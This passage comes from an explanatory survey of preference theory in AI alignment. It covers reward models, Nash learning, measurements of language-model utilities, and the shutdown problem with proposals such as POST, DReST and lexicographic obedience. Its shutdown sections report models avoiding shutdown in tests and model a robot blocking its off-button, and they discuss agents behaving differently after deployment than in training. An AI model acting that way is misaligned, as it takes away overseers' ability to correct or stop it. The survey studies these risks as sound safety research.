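If two answers score 2 and 0.5, for example, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives the first answer an 82% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula allows for disagreement and mistakes, but it can't represent a cycle. It puts the probability of choosing A over B above 50% only if r(A) > r(B). If most people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, the scores must satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The formula also restricts how strong the preferences can be. If people choose A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, it implies that they choose A over C by 4 to 1.

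### A cycle from three consistent raters

Suppose three doctors rank three answers to a medical question.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | A | B | C |
| Second doctor | B | C | A |
| Third doctor | C | A | B |

Two of the three doctors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each doctor's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences go in a circle, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls a Condorcet cycle. The same arithmetic applies to one person who switches between three transitive rankings.

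The ranking of A, B and C depends on how the developers collect their data. If the doctors compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, and the reward model predicts an even split on every pair. If they compare A with B ten times as often as either other pair, the scores rank A first, C second and B last, even though two of the three doctors prefer C to A.

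This is a problem for the reward hypothesis if the goal is to satisfy a group, because the group may have no single ranking for a reward function to represent. It doesn't show that a rational person may have circular preferences, since none of the doctors has them.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2024, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't assume a single score. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the method trains a preference model that takes two answers together as input and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. The model can therefore learn that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

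Training then becomes a game between two policies, won by the one whose answer the raters prefer. The aim is to find a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. With the three doctors, a policy that always gives A fails, because an opponent that always gives C beats it two-thirds of the time. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often succeeds. Against an opponent that always gives C, for example, it wins two-thirds of the time when it gives B, one-third when it gives A and half when it gives C, which averages to one half.

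Fishburn's theory of circular preferences treats the even lottery over A, B and C in the same way. Subtracting one half from the average chance that one policy beats another gives an example of his function φ.

When no answer wins a majority of raters against each alternative, the solution has to be random. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that a fixed answer cannot reflect a lack of consensus among the raters. That is a good reason to vary answers to questions of taste, but it is less reassuring in medicine, where a patient may get different advice each time they ask.

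Reward models were still the standard method when *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the game to more than two players. Much of the other recent work is mathematical. Most training algorithms add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the original model, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues note in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) that this biases the solution. They prove that one algorithm reaches the unbiased solution quickly if some solution gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. The three doctors' problem meets this condition, but a language model can also produce nonsense, which a good policy would give zero probability. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to diffusion models, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps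 the pairwise preferences but replaces the game with a random process that moves between answers.

### Utility Engineering

The best-known attempt to measure the preferences of language models is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders. The 23 models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and 18 open-source models from families such as Llama and Qwen. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current systems.

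They fitted the answers with a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Each outcome has a utility that varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs whose estimated utilities were close and outcomes they had seldom tested.

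They report that larger models came closer to satisfying the axioms in several ways:

- **Completeness:** larger models chose more decisively and were more consistent when the same comparison was presented differently.
- **Transitivity:** the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. If a model chose by tossing a coin, the chance would be 25%.
- **Expected utility:** the utility that a model assigned to a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. This also held when the model had to judge the probabilities for itself, as with the result of an election.

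The result on cycles is impressive because nothing in the question forces a model to rank hundreds of unrelated outcomes consistently. The result on lotteries is harder to interpret. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from choices between lotteries, whereas these utilities come from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. An agent could therefore satisfy all four axioms and still fail the test. Suppose its choices between sums of money put $50 halfway between nothing and $100, but it would rather have $50 than an even chance of $100. The lottery's utility is then below the average utility of its prizes, although the agent may only be cautious in the way Bernoulli described. Conversely, an agent could pass the test with a small average error and still violate the axioms in the pairs of choices that Allais devised.

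### What the models take the options to mean

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. This result drew the most criticism. One critic reran part of the study on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with a question that spelled out what the model would give up by choosing each option. The differences between nations and between religions were then much smaller. In the discussion that followed, Mazeika said that letting models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

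Mazeika and colleagues had checked whether wording mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels and put long software logs before the question. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But these changes were meant to preserve the question's meaning, so they didn't test the critic's view that the models had misunderstood it. If a model reads "ten people are saved" as news, it needn't assume that choosing the other option would let those ten people die.

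This is a practical case of Anand's problem about descriptions. His translation theorem shows that whether choices satisfy transitivity depends on how we describe the options. The experimenters treated each sentence as naming the same outcome in every comparison, but we don't know that the model did. A good fit is some evidence that it did, at least consistently enough to produce a ranking. But we can't infer from the fit what the ranked outcomes were, and the exchange rates depend on that.

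Critics also pointed out that the utilities may belong only to the character a model adopts by default. The study has evidence for this, because when the researchers told a model that it was a particular politician and asked the same kind of question, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

### Sparks of Rationality

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the four axioms one at a time. Their models were all open and mostly small: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Olmo 3 with 7 billion. They ran Qwen3 with and without written reasoning before the answer, and compared a reasoning version of Olmo 3 with an ordinary one. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

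| Axiom | Test | Example | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask the same question with the options in both orders. | $100 today or $105 tomorrow | Failing to decide, or changing the answer with the order |
| Transitivity | Ask about every pair from a set of three. | Telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that costs one, or staying silent and letting the person die | A cycle |
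| Continuity | Offer a sure sum against a lottery, raising the chance of the better prize in steps of 5%. | $20, or a chance of $30 and otherwise $10 | Switching between the two more than once |
| Independence | Compare two lotteries, then mix both with a third. | A 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise | A reversed preference |

Tak and colleagues report that models that reasoned before answering violated the axioms less often in every family they tested, while models that did not reason often failed even basic requirements. They also report that making a model act out an emotion, or adding a pattern associated with the emotion to its internal activity, slightly lowered its compliance with the axioms.

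The tests of completeness and transitivity are reasonable, but the tests of continuity and independence mostly don't address what critics of those axioms dispute. An agent that refuses any risk of getting $10 instead of $20 violates continuity, but passes because it switches only once, when the chance of $30 reaches 100%. In the example for independence, one lottery is better than the other at every level, so even someone who makes Allais's choices would pass. The researchers also told the models to maximise their monetary gain in both of these tests, so a failure is good evidence of confusion, but a pass mainly shows that the model followed the instruction.

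No people took the axiom tests. To compare the models with people, Tak and colleagues gave the models versions of well-known experiments and used published results for humans. With reasoning switched on, the smaller Qwen3 model behaved much like a maximiser of expected winnings. It took gambles when their average winnings exceeded the sure sum, weighted probabilities close to their stated values, and showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

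People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay for it, as Mandler would expect if their preferences are incomplete. Qwen3 did the opposite, asking an average of $5.17 to sell small items such as a mug but offering $7.89 to buy them. If it traded at these prices, it would lose an average of $2.72 each time it bought an item and resold it, like Grace's creature with the red and blue balls.

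Most of the models also strongly preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mixture, more so than people typically do. But only a red ball won the prize, so a model would also choose the first urn if it expected the second to contain fewer red balls. Ellsberg's argument requires a second choice to rule this out.

### Other tests and Allais-type choices

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Each model chose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer with a single token, the unit in which it produces text. A language model picks each token by converting internal scores into probabilities. For two options, the conversion is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores divided by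 a setting called temperature. In open models, the researchers could therefore read the scores directly instead of inferring them from choices.

The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they avoided investments with lower returns and higher risk. But changing an option's position on the list could change the value a model gave it, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly it preferred one of the original two to the other. The second failure violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns the other options available, as in Sen's example of the guest and the cake. This condition differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

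All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees, whereas Qwen3 was close to neutral when it reasoned first. The two results may be compatible, because the twelve models answered with a single token, which left no room for reasoning. Buchanan and Foster were also able to train an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, so the attitude they measured may not be a fixed feature of a model.

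Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave language models, including some that reason step by step, risky decisions in a range of scenarios. He found that they often took more risk to avoid losses than to make gains, as people do in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, but much depended on the language of the scenario.

None of these studies reports how language models answer Allais's own pair of questions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which is about aligning AI with human preferences, includes choices of this type, but its participants are people. Anyone who tests a model on them will have to allow for randomness in its answers, because *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) notes that random choice can produce Allais's pattern even in an agent that maximises expected utility.

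For example, suppose $3,000 has a utility of 1 and $4,000 has a utility of 1.2. A sure $3,000 then beats an 80% chance of $4,000 by 0.04, and a 25% chance of $3,000 beats a 20% chance of $4,000 by 0.01. Suppose also that a model chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores equal to 50 times the expected utilities. It takes the sure $3,000 88% of the time, but takes the 25% chance of $3,000 only 62% of the time, because the second pair is closer. In 33% of trials it will switch in Allais's direction, choosing the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. It will switch in the opposite direction in 7%. An experimenter who counted switches would mistake this noise for a systematic violation of independence. Asking the model to put a value on each lottery would be a better test.

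Another drawback of famous puzzles is that a model has probably read about them. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models' probabilities were coherent, as Savage's theory requires. When the questions were in English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, a mistake that psychology textbooks discuss in detail. Sonnet and Gemini occasionally made it in other languages. A less familiar set of questions tested how a probability should change as the amount of something increases. Even in English, all three models gave probabilities in the wrong order in 29% to 33% of these questions.

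*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reduces this problem by using invented currencies. It asks ChatGPT and Qwen to choose between 10 Tenits for certain and an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. A second question replaces the certain option with 10 Tanas. An agent that maximises expected utility cannot prefer the certain option both times, whatever the currencies are worth, because the lottery's expected utility is the average of the two certain options' utilities, and they cannot both be above their average. But an agent that does not know how to compare Tenits with Tanas might take the certain option both times without preferring it.

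### Forced choice and preferential gaps

An agent with a preferential gap between two options must still pick one if "A" and "B" are the only answers allowed. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no clear favourite, they often gave the same letter regardless of the order of the options, usually "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude. The three main studies would classify this behaviour differently.

| Study | How it would classify a model that answers "A" in both orders |
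|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | The model is indifferent. |
| Tak and colleagues | The model violates completeness. |
| Buchanan and Foster | The model satisfies completeness, because it chose from the menu, but fails a test of whether position matters. |

Mazeika and colleagues support their reading by showing that utilities fit the data much better when such answers count as an even split. But we would also expect an even split from a preferential gap. Allowing the answer "Indifferent", as Tak and colleagues do, doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap either, and a model may consider that answer for another reason. When they asked the larger Qwen3 model whether it preferred $20 or $30, its written reasoning alternated between "B", because $30 is more money, and "Indifferent", because an AI has no personal preferences.

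The small-improvement argument suggests a better test. Suppose a model, asked repeatedly to choose between a career in law and a career in poetry, picks each half the time. The experimenter adds a dollar to law, then to poetry, and has the model choose between each improved career and each of the originals. If the model always takes the extra dollar when both options are the same career, but still splits evenly between law and poetry, it has a preferential gap.

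The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues use could not fit these answers. It could explain why a dollar doesn't settle the choice between law and poetry by making the utility of at least one career vary widely. But it treats each outcome's variation as independent, so it would then predict that the language model often turns down the extra dollar even when the career is the same. A fit to 500 very different outcomes provides little evidence about such cases, because a gap shows up only when nearly identical options are compared.

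Even without gaps, a fitted utility function might not guide what a model does outside the experiment. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. *Do LLMs have desires* proposes the more demanding test of whether a model works harder when an outcome it chose in paired comparisons is at stake. Telling models to make their best effort did not raise their scores on standard benchmarks, so the experiment uses writing tasks, such as persuasive essays and grant abstracts, on which that instruction does improve the work.

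## AI designs that give up completeness or continuity

Thornley, who argued that no theorem forces capable agents to have complete preferences, wants developers to deliberately give AI systems preferential gaps. He thinks a system with gaps in the right places would do useful work and still let people switch it off. Other researchers propose lexicographic preferences, which violate continuity, for the same purpose.

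### The shutdown problem

Thornley (2024) asks in *The shutdown problem* how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that maximises expected utility usually tries to prevent or cause the press.

Suppose a warehouse robot's utility is the number of boxes it sorts in a day. It sorts 100 if it runs until evening, but only 20 if someone shuts it down at noon.

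| Action | Chance of shutdown at noon | Expected boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 60 |
| Block the button | 10% | 92 |
| Press the button | 90% | 28 |

The robot blocks the button, and would do so even if it had to give up as many as 32 boxes. We could give it a bonus of 80 for shutting down at noon, so that both outcomes have a utility of 100. But a bonus of 81 would give the robot a reason to press the button, and if a late delivery raised the evening total to 101, a bonus of 80 would again leave it with a reason to block the button. Some researchers suggest a bonus that adjusts automatically to keep the two outcomes equal. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that the agent would then act as if shutdown were impossible, and would have no incentive to keep its button working.

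Thornley's first theorem generalises the example. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six conditions behind it, three of which do most of the work:

1. The agent works backwards to predict what it will get if someone presses the button and what it will get if nobody does.
2. It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. Its actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each of these two lotteries.
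3. It likes a higher chance of the lottery it prefers. If it prefers the one without the press, it blocks the button, and if it prefers the other, it presses the button.

The remaining conditions are that preferences are transitive, that they do not depend on which other options are available, and that they satisfy a weak form of independence. Under this weak form, an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent to moving probability from one to the other. Giving up full independence would not help our robot, because blocking the button gives it a better chance of the better outcome. Even a cautious agent that follows Buchak's rule would block the button.

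The theorem applies only when the agent prefers one lottery to the other, but Thornley argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Completeness matters here because an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference only by being exactly indifferent, and one extra box is enough to end its indifference. A third theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* concerns patience. The more an agent cares about the future, the more it will sacrifice to control the button.

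Thorstad doubts that these results show dangerous AI systems would be hard to switch off. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent's preferences could depend on a request in the same way. He also points out that an existential catastrophe would defeat many goals an agent might have, so the agent could have its own reasons to accept shutdown before causing one.

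Some language models have avoided shutdown in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The behaviour may therefore have come more from confusion about the instructions than from a goal of staying on, but clearer instructions would not help with an agent whose goals favoured staying on.

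### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until it shuts down. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. He defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers one trajectory to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

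If our robot satisfies POST, it prefers sorting 20 boxes by noon to sorting 15 by noon, and 100 by evening to 95 by evening. But it has no preference between any day that ends at noon and any day that ends in the evening. This violates completeness because the lack of preference is a preferential gap rather than a tie. The robot still has no preference when the day that ends at noon improves from 15 boxes to 20.

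POST alone does not determine what the robot will do about its button, because blocking the button changes the probabilities of two trajectories rather than selecting one. Thornley and colleagues therefore add a principle that an agent lacking a preference between two lotteries will not want to accept a loss to shift probability from one to the other. They compare an agent that violates this principle to someone who freely decides to toss a coin between two options and then pays to bias it, when they could have chosen the favoured option for free. Thornley and colleagues expect training to remove this kind of waste from advanced agents.

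Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some other conditions imply a more precise rule, Neutrality+. Take two plans, X and Y, that could each end at any of the same finite set of times. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state the rule as follows. The agent chooses X if

u(X | l₁) + u(X | l₂) + … > u(Y | l₁) + u(Y | l₂) + …,

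where u(X | l₁) is the expected utility of X given that shutdown comes at time l₁. The chances of each shutdown time do not appear, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing them. If blocking the button costs the robot five boxes, the rule gives these results:

| Plan | Boxes if it stops at noon | Boxes if it stops in the evening | Sum | Expected boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 20 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
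| Block the button | 15 | 95 | 110 | 87 |

An expected-utility maximiser blocks the button because it expects 87 boxes if it does and 60 if it doesn't. The robot with Neutrality+ leaves the button alone because 120 is more than 110. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down.

Neutrality+ also conflicts with independence, which can bring the original problem back. Suppose that on half of all days no deliveries arrive and the robot sorts nothing. Before it knows whether deliveries will arrive, it can arrange to block the button on delivery days only, again at a loss of five boxes. Delivery days would then make up a larger share of the days that last until evening, so the average for those days rises from 50 boxes to about 61, while the average for days that end at noon falls from 10 to 2.5. The sum rises from 60 to about 63.6, so the robot makes the arrangement,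 although it would leave the button alone if it already knew that deliveries were coming.

Thornley and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. This assumption is plausible when resistance simply uses up time or effort, but it fails here because the robot can choose which days to prolong.

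### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues ran the first tests in 2024 with very simple agents, which stored a separate policy for each situation instead of using a neural network. The agents moved around a small grid with walls, coins and a button that delayed shutdown. In the main example, shutdown came after four steps, or after eight if the agent pressed the button. The best coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in the four-step run and 3 in the eight-step run.

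Each agent played the same grid many times in a row. For a coin of value c, it received a reward of

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, n is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect on a run of this length. Thornley and colleagues set λ at 0.9. After two long runs, a third long run multiplies the reward by 0.9 and a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can. They call the scheme Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

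They measured two things. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length,

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the different lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

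In 2026, Cullen and colleagues tested whether the method works in unfamiliar settings. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with different designs. They also trained a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar problems, each with five possible answers. In one prompt, the model can collect a coin worth 2 without pressing the button or a coin worth 4 after pressing it. The ideal model chooses each of these half the time and never chooses a wasteful answer.

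| Agents | Setting | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, ordinary reward | The training grid | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| Simple agents, DReST | The training grid | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| Neural networks, DReST with PPO | New grids | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural networks, DReST with A2C | New grids | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model, DReST | New prompts | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The neural networks were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

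These results concern choices between outcomes that are certain, but the case for the proposal depends on what agents do when they can pay to change the odds. According to an online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues also tested this by letting language models pay to influence when shutdown came, a choice the training had not covered. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on at most 1% afterwards. This is a large improvement, but a neutral agent should never pay, and Qwen still did so about three times in ten. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of agents' work into shutdown evaluations, which offers a way to run more varied tests.

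DReST might teach an agent to value an even mix of short and long runs, rather than to have no preference between them, because the reward is highest when the two are equally common. Such an agent would behave perfectly in the grids, but if people were likely to shut it down early, it might give something up to make a long run more likely. Only tests in which agents can give something up to change the odds can distinguish this agent from one that has no preference about length.

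### Whether the gaps would last and what they would cost

Further training could remove the gaps. The simple agents trained on an ordinary reward learned to press the delay button almost every time, because longer runs offered a better coin. A neutral agent would face the same incentive if its developers later trained it on that kind of reward.

Thornley and colleagues answer that developers can apply the DReST discount to any reward they need. To keep the gaps, developers would probably have to apply it in all later training that rewarded longer runs. They would also need a rough idea of how much the agent could earn at each length, but an error in that estimate need not make the training fail. In another experiment, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and trained agents to choose between a coin worth 1 on a run of one length and a coin of a different value on a run of the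 other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth anything from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose each length at least 11% of the time.

An agent might also learn to be neutral in training and behave differently once deployed. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but think it is smaller for neutrality than for human values, because neutrality is much simpler to learn.

A capable agent need not fill the gaps in its preferences for its own benefit, since Petersen's rule lets it avoid losses without doing so. But Thornley expects training to stop agents from paying to bias a coin they have chosen to toss, so he needs training to remove that waste while leaving the gaps alone. These aims are compatible, because a gap causes losses only if the agent handles it badly. Still, the language models that continued to pay suggest that agents do not automatically learn to stop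 paying.

Thorstad's other objection is that these designs impose a high "safety tax" by making AI systems perform worse. The usefulness score does not capture all of this loss in performance. In the first grid, an agent that always takes the long run can collect a coin worth 3 every time, while a perfectly neutral agent collects 3 half the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.5. Both can score close to 1 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the average value of coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "usefulness", but an agent that maximised this average would have to prefer longer runs.

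The tax may be smaller outside the grids. A robot with Neutrality+ does the best job it can for each time at which shutdown might come, rather than tossing a coin to decide when to stop work. Its owners should be willing to lose some boxes in exchange for a robot that leaves the button alone. The loss is harder to accept if a flat battery also counts as shutdown, since the robot would then have no reason to recharge in order to keep working. Its developers would have to distinguish the interruptions it should ignore from those it should prevent.

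### Robots that serve someone else's preferences

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a different design, a robot whose only aim is to satisfy a human's preferences. The robot learns them from the human's choices. It can then carry out a new plan, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either allows the plan or switches the robot off. They argue that a safe robot needs all three features in their title.

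The argument for uncertainty extends earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes has an expected value of 6, because she allows the plan only when it is good. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is still worth 5. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, acting gives 10 and deferring to this fallible human gives only 9, so the robot bypasses her.

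A robot must be uncertain to defer, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. A robot that was 99% sure its plan was good would still act, because it would expect 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from deferring. In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues found that a robot with a single best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

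The argument for incompleteness concerns the human's preferences, whereas Thornley wants the agent's own preferences to be incomplete. Suppose a shop manager cares about both cost and goodwill. An immediate refund scores 2 for cost and 8 for goodwill, while asking the customer to return the product first scores 7 and 4. If she has to choose and gives cost a weight of 0.4 and goodwill 0.6, the refund scores higher, at 5.6 against 5.2. If she weights the two equally the next day, the return scores higher, at 5.5 against 5. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her changing answers as mistakes. If it is also certain what that function is, it will act without consulting her.

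Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to tell the robot that two options are incomparable, which the usual method of training language models on forced choices does not allow. This is a good criticism of forced-choice data, but it does not show that every safe robot must model incomplete preferences. A robot that wrongly treated the manager as error-prone might still defer if it was uncertain enough. When the robot allows for incomparability, their theorem shows only that no other action is better than deferring. The robot may be unable to compare deferring with acting, and the theorem does not settle what it should do in that case.

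The results also assume that the robot should maximise human preferences and that it learns by Bayesian updating. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the human has no reason to lie to such a robot. But they acknowledge that their guarantees can fail if the robot and the human have different beliefs about the world, even if their preferences are the same.

### Giving shutdown strict priority

For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues give the robot a bonus, γ, for obeying the human's current instruction to shut down or stay on. Its total utility is the bonus plus the value of its work. Suppose each task is worth between 0 and 10, γ is 11, and the human has told the robot to shut down.

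| Robot's response | One task | Three tasks | Three tasks, lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys, with work worth nothing | 11 | 11 | (1, 0) |
| Disobeys, with perfect work | 10 | 30 | (0, 30) |

With one task, the robot obeys because obeying is worth 11 and disobeying is worth 10. It disobeys when there are three tasks, because disobeying is then worth 30. A larger bonus for obedience would fix this case, but the robot could still face a list of tasks long enough to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make the robot obey, but it could not then choose between an obedient plan with work worth 3 and another with work worth 7, since both totals would be infinite.

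A lexicographic utility solves both problems. Its first number is 1 if the robot obeys and 0 if it does not, and its second is the value of the robot's work. The robot prefers (1, 0) to (0, 30), and (1, 7) to (1, 3). This violates continuity, because no amount of work can make up for any risk of disobedience.

Benavoli and colleagues think developers should build this priority into the robot, because the priority is hard to learn from examples. If the data did not record which instruction the human had given, the robot would learn to prefer whichever was more common, shutting down or staying on. But strict priority is not always necessary. If the value of the robot's work has an upper limit, a large enough finite weight can produce the same choices between outcomes that are certain, as with the woman who refused to risk her life for $100.

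More seriously, obeying an instruction is only part of Thornley's problem. Suppose our warehouse robot always obeys. If nobody tells it to shut down, it gets (1, 100), and if someone does, it gets (1, 20). The first numbers tie and 100 is greater than 20, so the robot prefers not to receive the instruction and has a reason to prevent it. Thornley's first theorem does not rely on continuity, so giving up that axiom is not enough to escape it. Benavoli and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the instruction as given and assuming that shutdown does not change the value of the work. They acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an agent might give something up now to control its button later.

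A designer could extend the first priority to cover future instructions, but the AI might then ignore its other goals. Benavoli and colleagues see the same danger in a strict rule against killing. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot with this rule might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They reply that shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, just as a pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off.

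This reply works for an instruction the robot has already received. The robot can obey it for certain in many different ways, so the first numbers often tie and the robot chooses by the value of its work. The reply fails for future instructions. If the robot receives commands by radio, moving to the far end of the warehouse might raise the chance of missing one by one in a billion. A robot that gave strict priority to receiving commands would stay beside the transmitter and leave the boxes unsorted. Better equipment would reduce the risk, but any remaining difference would outweigh all the robot's work. Its designers could tell it to ignore risks below some threshold, but its preferences would then violate independence, as did those of the woman who rounded her risk of death.
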